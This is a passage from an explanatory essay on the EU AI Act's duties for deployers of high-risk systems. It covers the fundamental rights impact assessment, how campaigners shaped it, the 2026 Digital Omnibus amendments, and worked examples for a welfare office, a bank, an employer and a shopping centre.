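The shared wording is stronger evidence. The coalition published its draft a year before Parliament voted. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the GDPR contained the six-week period or the list of bodies to notify, so Parliament almost certainly took them from the coalition.

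Parliament might have proposed a FRIA even without the campaign, because others had similar ideas earlier. In June 2021, five months before the coalition's first statement, the EU's data protection authorities argued in a joint opinion on the proposal that a provider cannot assess every use of its system, and that the deployer should make a more detailed assessment in context. However, they meant the existing DPIA, not a new duty. The Dutch interior ministry published its human-rights assessment for algorithms in the same year. In October 2021 Parliament itself called for a compulsory FRIA before police forces or courts deploy any AI system, although rights groups were already lobbying it on police use of AI.

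The campaign seems to have had little direct effect on the Council. Ministers still left the FRIA out after the October 2022 letter, and began to consider one only when they needed Parliament's agreement. The Spanish Presidency was already exploring a compromise before the coalition published its July statement.

An assessment by public authorities had enough other supporters that it might have become law in some form without the coalition. The coalition's influence was therefore greatest on the details of Parliament's article, many of which the Council removed. But some of the coalition's wording survived. Its draft required deployers to define the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" by a system. Parliament put those words into Article 29a, and they were still in the text that all 27 governments endorsed in February 2024.

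## What the law requires of deployers, compared with what was asked, 2024 to 2026

The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Parliament and the Council amended it before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows what the lawmakers added and struck out.

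The main deployer duties are in Articles 26 and 27. Article 26 applies to deployers of high-risk systems in general, and Article 27 requires some of them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Both articles apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

### Article 26: general duties

Like the Commission's 2021 draft, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. They must now keep the logs for at least six months. If deployers control the input data, they must ensure it is sufficiently representative as well as relevant. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

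The reporting rules are stricter than in the 2021 draft. A city that discovers a risk in its welfare-scoring tool must now inform the market surveillance authority as well as the vendor, and suspend use. The definition of "serious incident" now also includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. If a family wrongly lost its rent allowance because the tool discriminated, that could count as a serious incident, which it would not have under the draft. But the city still has no general duty to look for such cases.

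Article 26 also contains several duties that were missing from the draft:

- Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. Separate rules apply to the police.
- Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Parliament had wanted consultation.
- Public authorities must register their use of most Annex III systems, and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database.
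- Police who use facial recognition on recorded images to search for a suspect generally need authorisation from a court or a similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest.

### Article 27: the fundamental rights impact assessment

Three groups of deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before using an Annex III system: public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. The Act does not define "public services", but a recital mentions education, healthcare, social services and housing, so a private school would probably have to do one. Article 27 exempts systems used in critical infrastructure and does not cover AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a hospital scanner.

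The assessment has six elements:

1. the deployer's processes in which it will use the system;
2. how long and how often it will use the system;
3. the categories of people and groups likely to be affected;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
5. how the deployer will carry out human oversight;
6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures.

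The law requires less than the coalition asked for. Deployers do not have to examine whether the use is lawful or how it affects the environment. The coalition also wanted deployers to plan how to prevent or reduce harm, but the last element concerns what happens once harm occurs, so a city could arguably satisfy it with a good complaints desk.

The duty applies to the first use of a system, after which the deployer updates the information when it considers that something has changed. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier FRIA or rely on an assessment by the provider. Relying on the provider fits poorly with the main argument for a FRIA, which was that the provider knows too little about the setting. But a provider's assessment is unlikely to describe the city's own procedures, so a city that relied on it alone would probably not meet the requirements.

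The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 does not require the authority to approve them or reply. If the authority has allowed a system into use before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security, it may excuse the deployer from notifying.

The Omnibus changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. The 2024 wording, printed after the new text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, was that the FRIA "shall complement" a DPIA that already met some of the obligations. Deployers may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, but only where the DPIA already meets the obligation. A city therefore could not properly refer to a DPIA that ignored the effect of stopped payments, though whether anyone would notice the omission depends on how closely the authority reads what it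 receives.

The Omnibus also requires the FRIA template to allow such cross-references. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, wrote a draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, the draft's questions follow the six elements. The draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office has invited deployers to test it on one of their own systems. An explanatory notice covers who must do a FRIA and when.

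Deployers will have to submit the completed template with their notification. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, warned against treating such a form as a standard for compliance, because the decision to use AI in a public office is partly political. Article 27 does not prevent a deployer from writing more than the form requires.

### Demand and law compared

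| | Coalition's demand | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | All deployers of Annex III systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance |
| Consultation | Six weeks for public bodies and interested organisations to respond | Optional |
| Publication | All deployers publish the results | Public authorities publish a summary, except in policing and migration |
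| Bar on use | No use without adequate mitigation | No equivalent, but deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk |
| Complaints | The authority replies within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Explanation | Includes which data mattered most and what part a human played | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Penalties | Compensation from the deployer, in addition to the fines already proposed | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under Article 26; national penalties under Article 27 |

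The exception to publication covers some of the most sensitive uses. Police, migration and border authorities register in a non-public part of the database and do not have to enter a summary of the FRIA there. Private deployers such as banks do not have to register.

Article 99 sets the fine for breaching Article 26 but does not mention Article 27. Member states must still provide effective penalties for any breach of the Act, so ignoring Article 27 should be penalized, but the penalties may vary by country. Each state also decides how far it will fine its own public bodies, the main group that must carry out a FRIA. The AI Office can fine the operators it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, but it supervises deployers only if they belong to the provider's corporate group, which would rarely include a city or an ordinary bank.

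The coalition got part of what it wanted on complaints. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the market surveillance authority, so a campaign group does not have to wait for a victim to come forward. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not give the complainant a right to a decision.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 85 and 86, which have formally applied since 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply before then.

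### Four deployers

The welfare office has the most duties. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A fraud-scoring tool is most likely covered, though a city might argue that choosing which file to open first does not evaluate anyone's eligibility. If the tool is covered, the city must tell claimants about it, carry out a FRIA, notify the authority and publish a summary.

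The two cities that use the same tool differently would have to write different assessments. The city that stops payments during an investigation would have to describe that practice and the risks to the families affected. Article 27 therefore addresses the coalition's best argument, but it does not require that city to change its practice, and residents would see only a summary of the assessment.

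A bank that scores loan applicants must also carry out a FRIA, even though it is private. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt. The bank can meet its duty to monitor the system by following the governance rules in financial services law, and it will usually have a DPIA to draw on. It must tell applicants that it uses the system, but it sends the FRIA only to the authority. A rejected applicant could therefore ask for an explanation of the decision without seeing which risks the bank had identified.

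A private employer that uses software to filter CVs is using a high-risk system but normally does not have to do a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). It must still organise human oversight, keep logs and tell applicants about the software. Breaching Article 26 carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). A city that bought the same software to hire staff would have to do a FRIA. This difference reflects the special responsibility of public bodies and the compromise reached in negotiations more than the risk to the applicant.

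The shopping centre in EDRi's example would not have to do a FRIA either. Annex III now excludes facial authentication used only to confirm a person's identity, so Articles 26 and 27 do not apply. If the centre instead compared passing shoppers' faces with a watchlist, it would be using remote biometric identification, which is high-risk where the law permits it. Article 26 would apply, but Article 27 would not, because running a shopping centre is not normally a public service. Data protection law would apply in both cases and might well forbid the watchlist.

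### How the provider's classification affects the deployer

The duties in Articles 26 and 27 apply only if the system is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement first. If the system is exempt, neither the provider nor the deployer has the high-risk duties, and the people affected have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

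Suppose a city buys software from a vendor to summarise benefit claimants' letters about their circumstances. The vendor might conclude that the software only does preparatory work. The city would then have no duty under Article 27 to consider whether the summaries leave out important details when claimants write poorly in the local language, although the city would be much better placed than the vendor to notice such omissions.

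Despite the exemption, an Annex III system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which broadly means automatically using their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The welfare tool, the bank's credit scores and software that ranks job applicants would normally all do this, so the rule largely closes the gap that the Council's 2022 exemption for "purely accessory" output might have left.

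The provider must document its reasoning and register the exempt system. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position with Access Now and seven other organisations, reports that the Commission had proposed abolishing this registration. The Omnibus kept the requirement but removed two items from the entry: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. The entry must still state which condition the provider relies on. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a campaigner using the database would find it harder to judge whether the provider was right.

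### What else the Omnibus changed

The largest change was the Omnibus's sixteen-month delay of the Annex III rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. EDRi replied that the EU should have helped people prepare instead of reopening the law.

Systems placed on the market before the rules apply get further relief, because the rules cover them only if their design later changes significantly. According to a recital, this relief extends to later copies of the same model. On a literal reading, a bank could start using an older credit-scoring model in 2029 without doing a FRIA, as long as the model's design had not changed significantly. Few vendors leave their software unchanged for long, so much will depend on what counts as a significant change.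 EDRi warned that the rule gives providers a reason to get systems onto the market before the deadline.

The relief for older systems intended for public authorities ends on 2 August 2030, so a city already using the welfare tool might have almost four more years before it has to assess the tool.

The Omnibus also weakened the "AI literacy" duty in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025. Providers and deployers of any AI system had to ensure that their staff knew enough to use AI sensibly. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers thought the old duty was too burdensome, especially for small firms. EDRi objected that poorly trained staff are less able to challenge a system's output, for example in welfare decisions. Article 26 will still require training for those who oversee high-risk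 systems, so the change matters most for other staff and for the period before December 2027.

Another amendment allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The city could then check whether its tool selects disabled claimants unusually often. The vendor might be unable to test this for the local population. The amendment does not require deployers to make such checks, and EDRi feared that it would make the use of sensitive data in AI routine.

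Equality bodies and similar authorities must now go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents under the Act, though they keep any powers they have under other laws. This could slow down an equality body that wants to read a bank's FRIA, which is not public.

### Too little or too much?

In April 2024, EDRi, Access Now and other groups judged that the Act had failed to set a gold standard for human rights. Gill-Pedro notes that one of their complaints was that the Act does not require deployers to meaningfully involve the people affected. In June 2026, EDRi and its partners, again including Access Now, urged Parliament and the Council to reject the Omnibus. They welcomed the fact that the FRIA had survived industry pressure, but feared that deployers would cite their DPIAs and skip the rest of the FRIA.

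A study published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in December 2025 provides some evidence for that fear. It drew on interviews with providers, deployers and experts, and covered AI in asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. It found that many providers and deployers concentrated on data protection, paid less attention to other rights and lacked a systematic way to assess them. Interviews cannot show how common the problem is across the EU, and the deployers did not yet have to follow Article 27. Still, the findings suggest that many deployers will need more help than a form provides, and they support the older objection that deployers lack the skills for the task.

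Unlike the campaigners, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the high-risk rules too demanding. The lawmakers partly accepted this kind of criticism when they wrote in the Omnibus that compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. The criticism seems more persuasive about the technical requirements for providers than about Article 27, which requires a limited group of deployers to describe their plans and the risks. Even so, Article 27 might be burdensome for a small public body with no legal staff.

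Public bodies can probably do more than the Act requires. Gill-Pedro argues that the Act sets only a minimum for the FRIA, whereas it sets both a minimum and a maximum for providers' duties because different national product rules would obstruct trade. A city doesn't have to buy an AI system, so it may examine one more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, or refuse to use it. Gill-Pedro compares this with national rules on how shops sell goods, which the EU's Court of Justice generally allows if they treat domestic and foreign products alike. A city could even assess an ordinary spam filter if it feared losing emails from people in a mental health crisis.

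The argument is strongest for a public body's own decisions. It is weaker for a national law requiring private companies to carry out a FRIA, because according to the first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI unless it explicitly authorises them to. The clearest exception is employment, where Article 2 allows national laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI. A member state could therefore probably require private employers to assess systems that monitor their staff. It is less certain that it could require the same for software that screens job applicants, since applicants do not yet work for the employer.
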